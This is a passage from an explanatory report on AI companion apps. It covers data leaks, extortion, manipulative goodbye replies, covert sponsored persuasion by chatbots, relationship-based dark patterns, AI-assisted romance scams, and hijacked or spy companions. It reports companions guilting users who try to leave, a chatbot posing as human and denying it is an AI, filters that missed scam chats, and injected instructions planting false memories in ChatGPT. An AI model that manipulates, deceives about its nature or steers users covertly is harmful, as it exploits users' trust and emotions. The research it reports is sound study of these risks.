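Other companies have failed to secure users' conversations. Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images* describes how researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found in August 2025 that the developer of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, was streaming users' conversations from a server with no access controls. Anyone with the link could read the messages until the flaw was fixed on 19 September, according to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*.

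Bondu, which makes a talking plush toy for children, had a web console that accepted any Google account. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports that two researchers logged in and could read transcripts from virtually every child who had used the toy. Children are even less aware than adults that a company is listening, and they can't weigh the risk. Bondu closed the console quickly and found no sign of unauthorized use other than the researchers', according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*.

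The largest leak came from Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the exposed messages included requests for help with suicide notes. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* explains that the cause was a well-known mistake in setting up a database. Some users may have thought they were confiding in ChatGPT, but a company most of them had probably never heard of was keeping their entire chat history.

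The remaining figures in the table come from Have I Been Pwned's public register of breaches (*Muah.AI Data Breach*), heise online (*Data leak at pornographic AI platform MyLovely.ai*) and Daily Security Review (*AI Companion Apps Expose Millions of Intimate Messages after Unprotected Kafka Instances*).

| Product | What got out | People affected | Extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.ai | Email addresses and users' prompts, many of them sexual | 1.9 million email addresses | Reported, basis unclear |
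| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat | 43 million messages, 600,000 images and videos, purchase records | Over 400,000 | No known case |
| Bondu | About 50,000 chat logs, with children's names, birth dates and family details | Virtually every child who used the toy | No known case |
| Chat & Ask AI | About 300 million messages | 25 million | No known case |
| My Lovely AI | Email addresses, 113,000 explicit prompts, links to generated images | About 106,000 | Predicted, not shown |

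Chat & Ask AI is not a companion app, so a count of companion app leaks would exclude it, but its leak exposed about ten times as many people as those from Muah.ai, My Lovely AI, Chattee and GiMe combined.

More leaks are likely. *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book*, published in March 2026 by the security company Oversecured, describes security holes in several popular companion and chatbot apps. One app contained its developer's private key for Google's cloud service. Another would let any other app on the phone insert code into a conversation the user believed was private. An attacker might use a hole like that to read the user's messages or to write to the user as the companion. Finding these holes does not show that anyone has exploited them.

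### Whether blackmail followed

Within weeks of the Muah.ai theft, there were reports that blackmailers had contacted senior IT employees and demanded access to their employers' systems instead of money, according to *The muah.ai data breach*, a briefing for corporate lawyers by the law firm Linklaters. Some of the stolen prompts asked for sexual images of children. Making or possessing such images is a serious crime in the UK, so the users who wrote those prompts would have been under immense pressure to comply with blackmailers.

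On 11 October 2024, Malwarebytes added that nobody yet knew whether the blackmailers' threats drew on people's real activity or only on the leaked email addresses. A criminal can send the same threat to every address on a list without reading anyone's prompts. ThaiCERT's *Data Leaked by ShinyHunters Used in Sextortion Email Scam* (2026) describes a similar campaign, whose emails demanded $2,000 in Bitcoin and claimed that the sender had taken over the victim's camera and microphone. Some of the addresses had appeared in earlier leaks, but there was no evidence that the senders had access to anyone's device.

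If the Muah.ai threats were like these, the breach gave criminals a list of people who would be easy to frighten, and what users had confided mattered little. The reports about IT staff suggest otherwise, since somebody would have had to look up who the victims were and where they worked. But Linklaters was repeating other people's reports and did not document a case.

In 2015, hackers exposed the users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and blackmailers then sent out a huge number of demands, some for $2,500 in Bitcoin. Malwarebytes expects criminals to blackmail users of My Lovely AI too, because nearly 70,000 of the explicit prompts can be traced to individual accounts.

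The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that blackmail is rare, because victims have good reason to keep quiet. Someone who pays a blackmailer to keep her conversations secret is unlikely to tell a reporter or the police about them. Journalists tried to contact dozens of people in the Muah.ai data, including some whose prompts described abuse, and none replied.

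## How operators can use the bond to keep users and sell to them

An operator can profit from a user's attachment without leaking anything she has confided. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. A user who is fond of her companion is more likely to renew her subscription, buy the companion a new outfit, and stay long enough to see another advertisement.

An operator's incentives depend somewhat on how it makes money. Advertising revenue grows with every extra minute of use. An operator that charges a flat subscription earns more when users renew, and it has to pay for the computing power each extra message uses. It therefore has good reason to make users attached but less reason to prolong their conversations.

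### Goodbyes

Some people say goodbye to chatbots before they leave, which they seldom do with other software. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched about 25,700 conversations with three chatbots for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, which dates from 2008, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. The share was over half in the longest conversations, though these also have more chances to include such a phrase. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says that the operator of an app that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment to delay the user.

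The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. It made small talk for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, looking for attempts to make the user stay.

In the mildest attempts to keep the user from leaving, companions hinted that she was going too soon ("You're leaving already?"). Others pressed her with questions, ignored her goodbye, or offered her a reason to stay, such as a selfie the companion had supposedly taken that day. Some claimed they existed only for her and begged her not to go. A few role-played grabbing her by the arm and told her she was not leaving.

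Such attempts appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellness companion, made none. The other five apps made 374 attempts in 1,000 replies, which gives the study's main figure of 37.4%. With Flourish included, the rate is 31% of 1,200 replies. The paper's abstract gives 43% for all six apps, which doesn't match the app-by-app counts and may be left over from an earlier draft. None of these figures is weighted by how many people use each app, so none is the rate a typical user would encounter.

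The most common tactic was to hint that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Such hints appeared in about a third of the 374 replies, though a polite host might say the same thing. Excluding every reply that contained one leaves 246, about a quarter of all replies from the five apps, and these are harder to excuse as good manners.

The audit also can't show where the pleas came from. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters. Users write many of the characters on such apps, so a character may be clingy because its author wanted it to be. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from developers' instructions or from training, and whether the designers knew about them. The replies also weren't closely tied to how the apps made money. Three of the five apps carried advertising, and those three included the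 two with the highest rates of these replies and the one with the lowest.

Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider more than profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

### What kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pleas worked by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built for the study on GPT-4. Each person then picked a goodbye from a short list, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then end the conversation with a button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

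In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a two-line goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table covers both experiments and the audit. The neutral farewell was friendlier in the first experiment than in the second.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
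|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaining that she hasn't answered | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hinting that she is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Saying it needs her | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The 14-fold rise in engagement that news reports often mention is the increase in the average number of messages after the hook, from 0.23 to 3.60. The ratio is so large partly because almost nobody writes again after a polite farewell. The hook kept people for about 80 seconds more.

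Afterwards, people rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five replies, but none of the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people wrote a quick protest and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

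These people stayed to find out what Jessie would say, or to tell it off, but they didn't enjoy themselves more as a result. This weakens the defence that an operator is only giving people more of what they like. However, they rated their feelings only after the conversation ended, so the ratings may partly reflect how it went.

Politeness probably kept some people too, though the researchers didn't ask about it. They read 250 conversations in which people had written back. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and more than 40% answered courteously. One person who was trying to leave assured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another, after being grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening.

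The hook worked as well on people who had talked to Jessie for five minutes as on those who had talked for fifteen, so it evidently doesn't need a bond to work. But neither group had formed one, so the comparison can't show what a plea would do after a year of nightly conversation. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter little between strangers, and a woman who would mourn her companion might find "I need you" much harder to ignore. On the other hand, the participants said goodbye because the experiment required it, and a hook might work less well on users with a better reason to leave, such as having to be up at six.

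### What clinginess costs the operator

Manipulative goodbyes can also drive users away, as the table's last column suggests. People who read that a companion had grabbed the user or said it needed her were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more inclined to think that someone should sue the company. After the Jessie experiment, participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot had been clingy and possessive, and one compared it to an abusive former girlfriend.

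People rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but were no more inclined to quit, even though it had kept participants longest. The risk of losing users, which Velez and colleagues argue manipulative companies face, therefore offers little protection here. A company that tested many goodbyes and kept whichever held users best without annoying them would probably end up with hooks, even if nobody there intended any harm.

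In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas calls the tactics that people don't notice especially pernicious. But in the Harvard Gazette, he suggests that companies reconsider these tactics or at least use only some of them, and the second option would leave users with the ones they are least likely to resent. Awareness may help a little. *The Prompt*, a 2026 summary of the research from the HBS AI Institute, reports that curiosity influences people less when they perceive that a reply is meant to manipulate them.

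### Selling inside the conversation

Once a user stays, the operator can sell her things. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how well a chatbot does this. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles, and the readers understood that they would receive it. Software had secretly picked one in five of the books on offer at random and marked them as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

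| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 4% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 10% |

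People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the chat format alone made little difference. Instructing the models to persuade made a large difference, and all five followed that instruction about equally well. Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to an openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although most of those who did could say which books it had favoured.

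The chatbots may have sold the sponsored books partly by underselling the others. They praised nearly every sponsored title, but praise did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice. Attaching caveats to the other books and describing them flatly did. The experiment did not control when the chatbots did this, so it may not have caused the choices. But it would explain why people noticed so little, since a shopper can discount a gushing recommendation but has no reason to suspect a dull description of another book.

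With the labels and the warning, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower. That difference could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. The comparison is a little less secure because the researchers recruited the labelled group a few weeks after the group without labels. More than half of the people who knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one of them.

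It is less clear that the persuasion hurt anyone. Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of their book, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. When they then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly a seventh, in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Most people seem to have been content with what they got, but the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, so even a random pick was unlikely to be terrible. If the woman who lost her job asked her companion about money and it steered her to a random lender, she could do much worse.

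### Small talk and sales

Friendliness may make a chatbot worse at selling. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In each, about 400 people read a scripted chat and imagined being the customer. In the first two, the customer wanted to know where a parcel was, and the shop's AI representative either looked it up at once or first chatted about the flu season for six turns. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 4.9 for the chatty version and 5.8 for the plain one in the first experiment, and 5.3 and 5.9 in the second.

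People found the small talk unexpected and awkward, which accounted for much of the drop. In the third experiment, people could share ten points, which they believed were worth money, with the representative. They gave the chatty one slightly fewer (5.4 against 6.0). In the fourth, people responded much better to small talk related to the purchase than to talk about flu (4.9 against 3.7). That experiment had no group without small talk, so it doesn't show whether relevant small talk is better than none.

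These results conflict less with Salvi and colleagues' than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues measured what people chose, while this study mostly measured how satisfied people expected to be. Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbots also talked about books to people who wanted a book, whereas six turns about flu would irritate most people trying to find a missing parcel, whoever was talking.

Neither team tested a companion that someone already knew. People's expectations of a companion are nearly the reverse, since they come for small talk and would be surprised by a sales pitch. If awkwardness comes from broken expectations, a companion that interrupted a consoling conversation to recommend a loan would probably put its user off, but mentioning the same loan when she asked how to pay the rent might not. An operator can also avoid the awkwardness by using what she tells the companion to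 choose the advertisements she sees elsewhere, as Meta does.

### Taking the companion away

An operator has great power over people who are attached to its product, as Replika's users found out in 2023. On 3 February the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide and without warning users. Companions that used to flirt back now answered, "let's change the subject."

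In their earlier study of Replika, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February of that year. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Negative posts made up a larger share than before on almost every remaining day of the month. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

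People who post on a Replika forum are probably among the app's most devoted users, so the numbers don't show how the average user felt. Some of the anger was also what customers ordinarily feel when they lose something they paid for. But sadness rose too, and moderators worried about suicide, which is rare after a software update.

On 24 March, Luka offered the old version back to anyone who had signed up before 1 February, but not to later customers.

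Luka removed a feature people paid for in response to a regulator that could have fined it up to €20 million, and nothing suggests that it did so to put pressure on users. But Luka also set the terms on which users got their companions back, and users could not take them to another company. A less scrupulous operator in that position could charge for the restoration. It could also make a companion slightly colder towards users whose subscriptions had lapsed, which would be much harder to detect.

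Repeated changes of this kind might also strengthen unhealthy attachment. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises De Freitas's view that attachment can become anxious and dysfunctional when a companion responds inconsistently, for example after an abrupt update.

### Paying for closeness

Some apps charge for the relationship itself. At the time of the change, Replika's basic chat was free, but users who wanted their companion to be a partner or spouse had to subscribe, for $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

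Charging for romance is not deceptive if the price is clear, but an offer is harder to defend if the companion first creates the need that the purchase satisfies.

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes seven patterns a companion might use to keep users and sell to them. Each exploits an impulse that normally helps people look after their relationships. The examples come from people in romances with AI, the chat histories of 85 young ChatGPT users, and the researchers' own test conversations on Character.AI.

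One such impulse is the wish to make up after a quarrel. Users described companions that picked fights by accusing the user of not really loving them. One explained that arguments used up the free messages quickly, "and then you have to pay." Another impulse is to look after someone who seems to be in need. Some companions begged users not to abandon them, and some asked users to earn money for them by doing chores. An app that sells virtual gifts could use that impulse to sell more of them.

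Other companions told users that their friends or family would not understand them, which makes the companion harder to give up. Some treated trivial remarks as brave confessions, which made users feel closer to them than they had reason to. The remaining patterns are endless follow-up questions, excessive praise, and talking users out of their own judgement. At least one user complained to ChatGPT that its charm was tempting them to subscribe again.

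In their position paper, Hiniker and colleagues don't say how often any of this happens, and much of what they write about revenue concerns what a company could do. The user who had to pay after arguments may have been using an app designed to provoke them, or one that just had a quarrelsome character and a message limit, and she would have paid in either case.

### How common these designs are

For *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) found 489 apps advertising AI companionship in Apple's and Google's stores in late 2025. They tried 30 of them: the ten with the most reviews, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten chosen at random from all the others.

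| Design | Ten most-reviewed apps | Other 20 apps |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for better chat, such as unlimited messages | 7 | 12 |
| Levels to climb, such as an "intimacy" level | 7 | 5 |
| In-app currency for watching advertisements | 2 | 4 |
| Payment for explicitly sexual chat | 2 | 3 |
| In-app currency for time spent in the app | 1 | 2 |
| A message in the companion's voice pleading with the user as she closes the chat | 0 | 2 |

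Brigham and colleagues warn against treating these counts as representative. They also didn't buy subscriptions, so they relied on what the apps advertised about paid features. The most popular apps appear to use levels more than the others, but the samples are so small that the true difference could be much smaller.

Pleading looks rare in the table, but Brigham and colleagues examined what the app displayed when they closed a chat, whereas De Freitas and colleagues examined what the companion replied when someone said goodbye. An app can have an ordinary exit button and still have a companion that pleads with users to stay.

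Several apps use the companion to sell to users. EVA AI Girlfriend presented advertisements for its premium subscription as though the companion had written them. Anna AI Sweetheart gave users one "gem" for every five minutes they spent in the app. Linky AI offered its own currency to users who uploaded photos or supplied their height, weight and occupation, and PolyBuzz sold currency at a steep discount to those who linked a credit card. Replika showed the companion with its arms crossed and the words "Is this the end?" when the researchers tried to delete their account.

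Most of these techniques are familiar from mobile games, which also sell outfits and reward people for coming back. But a user who ignores her companion for a week may feel that she has neglected someone, rather than just losing some points as she would in a game. Brigham and colleagues call these designs only potential dark patterns because nobody has yet tested how they affect people in companion apps.

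### Where attraction becomes exploitation

A companion does not become exploitative just because people love it or pay for it. Cafés hire friendly staff and novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and hardly anyone objects. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, tells Karpas that a dark pattern can be any interaction that nudges the user in a direction that puts the company's interest first. That definition is too broad to separate exploitation from ordinary selling, because it also covers every honest offer of a subscription.

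Hiniker and colleagues propose a stricter rule of never designing for attachment for its own sake. A therapy chatbot may build rapport because rapport helps the patient, but the operator should be able to name the benefit. This rule works well for therapy but less well for companions, because company is the benefit many users come for, and it's hard to provide good company without users growing attached.

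It seems better to ask what the operator uses the attachment for. A user who wants warmth and pays for it is buying the bond itself, and she can decide whether it's worth $20 a month. The operator exploits her when it uses the bond to get something else that she would refuse if she weren't afraid of hurting or losing the companion, or if she knew why the companion was asking. The second condition is close to Baier's test of whether a relationship would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on.

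By this standard, selling unlimited chat for a monthly fee or virtual outfits is ordinary commerce. A companion that says it will be cold unless the user buys it a coat is exploiting her. Picking a quarrel just before her free messages run out is also exploitative if the operator arranged it or knowingly allows it. So is saying "I need you" after she has said she wants to go to bed. The hook is harder to judge because it relies on curiosity rather than fear. It is exploitative if the companion had nothing to tell her and the operator keeps the line only because it makes users stay longer.

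Advertising is harder to judge, because a user can know that an offer is an advertisement without knowing how her companion is steering her towards it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, shoppers could see from a label that a book was sponsored, but not that the chatbot was talking down competing books. To pass Baier's test, the operator would have to disclose the steering too, and few probably would.

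Some people may also want behavior that fails this standard. A user might enjoy a possessive partner as fiction, as others enjoy jealous lovers in novels, while knowing that the pleading is scripted. If she has asked for it and can turn it off, the operator is giving her what she wants. But Hiniker and colleagues interviewed a user who disliked how her companion kept begging her not to abandon it. Sometimes she comforted it, and sometimes she pressed the button for a different reply and then felt guilty, as though she had ignored what it said.

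## How outsiders can use a bond, or imitate one

An outside attacker doesn't control the companion a user is fond of, so he has to gain her trust another way. He can build a new bond with her under a false identity, publish his own chatbot and let people grow attached to it, or take over a companion she already trusts. Criminals build false bonds on an industrial scale and now use AI to do it. There is much less evidence of hostile or hijacked companions, though writers on national security have warned about them.

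### Inside the scam compounds

Criminal syndicates run many romance-baiting scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked people do much of the work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, and 30 had more senior roles, such as compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist.

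Workers begin by contacting strangers in bulk, perhaps with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. Within a few conversations they find out a person's job, family background and investment experience, and they drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They write to the rest for weeks or months, posing as someone attractive and successful. One survivor had played a woman in the beauty industry, which most men wouldn't ask much about. Once the target trusts this person, the worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist, who introduces a fake investment site, often lets the victim withdraw some early "profits", and then presses for much larger sums.

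In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the messaging that comes before the handover. Much of this messaging follows a script, and a language model could write it. The figure measures how much of the division's work AI could take over, which is more than it has taken over so far.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies based on the chat so far. A few groups were testing ways for one worker to keep up several conversations at once. But nobody described an AI that built a victim's trust from start to finish without a human. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. This obstacle will probably shrink as models get cheaper.

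OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly reports that the criminals and propagandists whose accounts the company closed mostly added AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an unusually automated scam that the company named Date Bait. A network very likely based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, automated replies and human workers kept up the flirtation until a "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which it couldn't verify.

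OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, whose workers used dating personas to win people's trust before offering them fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold.

### A week with a human and an AI

The researchers who interviewed the insiders also tested whether an AI could do the trust-building stage alone. For seven days, 22 people, mostly from a university community, spent at least 15 minutes a day exchanging WhatsApp messages with each of two partners. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both worked from a plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. Software delayed the AI's replies, split up its long messages and added typing errors. Participants believed both partners were human.

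By the end, people trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). The clearest differences were in emotional (affective) trust and in how connected they felt. The AI also rated higher on reliability, which reflects cognitive trust, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) installed the AI's app and about four (18%) installed the human's. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03), but if nobody installed both, it easily could (p ≈ 0.18). The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some people may have just found the AI's app more useful.

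The human partners weren't real scammers either. They chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, without months of practice or the threat of a beating, so real scammers might have done better. The AI may also have won partly because it was more attentive. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

The experiment shows that an AI can win people's trust when they take it for a person, but not that it would win as much trust from people who, like users of companions, know it is an AI. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, whereas guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The researchers put this down to hindsight, but the AI must still have left clues that people could recognize once they had a reason to look. A few people had been suspicious during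 the week, including one who asked whether the partner was using AI to answer and accepted the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects.

The AI companies' own protections did little to prevent this. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's instructions, which told it not to reveal that it was an AI. They asked each model 100 times, in five different ways, whether it was an AI. None ever admitted it, though newer models may behave differently.

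The researchers also ran three content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, each covering a week. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's 2% and Google's 1.6%, but every flag was a false alarm about a harmless line. One friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness was flagged as harassment. The researchers therefore put the detection rate at zero. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of conversations in which a scammer demanded unpaid tax, because such scams rely on threats. In the early weeks of a romance-baiting scam, the messages are much like those a kind friend would send, so a filter that checks one message at a time has no harmful content to detect.

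### What victims report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of online crime, counted AI-related complaints separately for 2025. The table gives the figures from its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) for the two most relevant categories.

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Linked to AI | Losses | Linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |
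| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |

These shares almost certainly understate how often criminals use AI. Victims can report only what they notice, and the FBI says many don't realise how far AI may be involved. All 34 insiders who discussed AI said they used it, but a victim who received a fluent message in her own language would have no reason to mention a chatbot.

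The categories don't match romance-baiting well either. A victim who lost her savings on a fake trading site may well appear under investment fraud, even if the scam began as a romance. The romance category also covers "distress" scams, in which criminals clone a relative's voice and fake an emergency. People reported losing more than $5 million to these scams.

Losses to confidence and romance fraud rose by 38% from 2024 to 2025. AI may have contributed, but the FBI has no comparable AI figures for earlier years, and reported losses to many other frauds rose too.

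These scams work well, with or without AI. In 2025 FBI agents contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. One woman was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. The FBI referred 38 of these victims for suicide intervention.

### Companions published in bad faith

An attacker who publishes his own chatbot can admit that it is a chatbot and hide only its purpose and who reads the conversations. Zhan and colleagues' prying chatbots succeeded, which suggests that this could work well for collecting secrets.

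Someone who publishes a character can also exploit the trust that users already have in a real person. Linky AI, which has more than 10 million downloads from Google's app store, hosts crude imitations of at least a dozen well-known people, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*. Its advertisements invite users to build girlfriends who look like "a friend, colleague, or ex." The obvious victims are the people whose faces users copy without asking, but fans could be victims too. A fan might extend some of her parasocial bond with a singer to a chatbot that uses the singer's name, and the chatbot's maker could exploit that. Nothing suggests that anyone has exploited fans this way on Linky AI.

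Attracting users is probably harder than building the chatbot, because app stores are already crowded with companion apps. The Date Bait network paid for targeted advertisements, which OpenAI believes were a key reason people responded. The network's AI receptionist seems to be the closest documented case of a hostile companion, but it handled only the first contact, and the men it talked to may have thought it was a woman.

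### Taking over a companion the user already trusts

An attacker who took over an existing companion would inherit trust built up over months. Suppose the woman who lost her job has talked to the same companion for a year. If the attacker used it to suggest that she move her savings into a particular fund, she would probably assume the advice came from the companion she knew.

Someone who stole a user's password could read her old conversations and, on services where users write their companion's personality, rewrite it. An attacker might also tamper with the companion's memory. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a web page or document could plant false memories in ChatGPT that carried over into later conversations. Attackers could also get in through security holes like those Oversecured found.

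An outsider could also buy the whole app. Replika's owner changed users' companions worldwide with one update, and a new owner of any companion app would have the same power, along with the stored conversations. Similarly, some buyers of browser extensions have added malicious code to ones that people had used safely for years.

Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich imagine a scenario in which regulators shut down a very popular companion in 2028 and rival companies offer counterfeit copies to its grieving users.

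It is uncertain whether users would notice if an attacker altered or replaced their companion. Replika's users complained loudly when their companions stopped flirting, which suggests that they notice changes in personality. But Hwang and colleagues found that people transfer much of what they feel for one companion to a new one, so a counterfeit might not have to be very convincing. An attacker could probably best avoid detection by keeping the companion's warmth and changing only an occasional piece of advice.

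There seems to be no public case of an attacker turning someone's companion against them in any of these ways. Effort and expense may be part of the reason. Hijacking an account takes work and reaches only one person, and a criminal who has read that person's conversations can already blackmail them or write to them in someone else's name without using the companion. Buying an app would reach every user at once, but it costs money and leaves a record of the sale.

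### Companions as spies

*Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, warned that companions could serve as honeypots, traps in which a spy uses romance or friendship to draw out secrets. A companion the writer created, called Jed, soon asked, "So what do you do?" A patient companion may especially appeal to people with security clearances, who are discouraged from telling friends and family about their work. What they confide then goes to a company they may know nothing about.

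In ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026), a lawyer who has represented clearance holders for 27 years also lists foreign influence among the risks. Experts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, want the US to ban AI companions from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to NewsUSA's *What AI Companions Mean for National Security* (2026).

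There is no public evidence that any state has used a companion app this way. The Scientific American article conceded that nothing suggested the most popular apps were exploiting anyone. Guillory and colleagues list real cases of harm, including a man whose chatbot encouraged him to assassinate the Queen of England, but attribute none of them to a foreign state.

But states do run honeypots with invented people. Mukhina (2026), in *Fast kill but also long game*, reports claims by Ukraine's security service, the SBU, that Russian honeypots have killed six Ukrainian soldiers and that the SBU has stopped more than 50 cases this year. The scheme can run for months. One of its three versions uses fake profiles of AI-generated women, but it isn't clear how many of the deaths involved them. The figures come from one side in a war. If they are roughly right, this is the most serious known harm from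 an imitated bond, and it didn't require a companion app.

Western governments mostly warn about similar methods. In February 2026 the US Army's counterintelligence command told soldiers to be suspicious of strangers who flirt with them (Slayton, 2026, *‘Are you a spy?’ Army warns against falling for a honeypot*). In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint bulletin about China's use of professional networking sites (AEI, 2026, *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced*). OpenAI also closed accounts, probably run from China, that had been used to draft emails from a supposed consulting firm to state-level US officials and policy analysts.

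In all of these cases the spy can choose the target. The owner of a companion app can't choose who downloads it, but could still reach many people with security clearances. Roughly four million Americans, about 1.5% of adults, hold one. If they were as likely as anyone else to use a companion, an app with 100,000 American adult users would have about 1,500 of them, and the owner could find them by having the companion ask users what they do. But most would know little that a foreign intelligence service wanted. A service that wanted to reach one particular engineer could write to her on LinkedIn for almost nothing. False identities are cheap too, and scam compounds often pay only $70 to $100 for the documents behind a dating profile.

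A spy can also abandon a fake profile in minutes. An app has a developer account, servers and usually a company behind it, and the operation would be over if investigators linked the app to an intelligence service. The app's owner could lower that risk by having the chatbot behave normally with everyone except people in sensitive jobs. Outside testers would then find nothing unless they posed as such people.

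The easiest way for a spy to get people's secrets might be to read conversations they have already had with AI companions, since that doesn't require running one. Several companies have left millions of intimate messages where almost anyone could find them, and a government may be able to order a company in its territory to hand over its users' chats.

### Companions as propagandists

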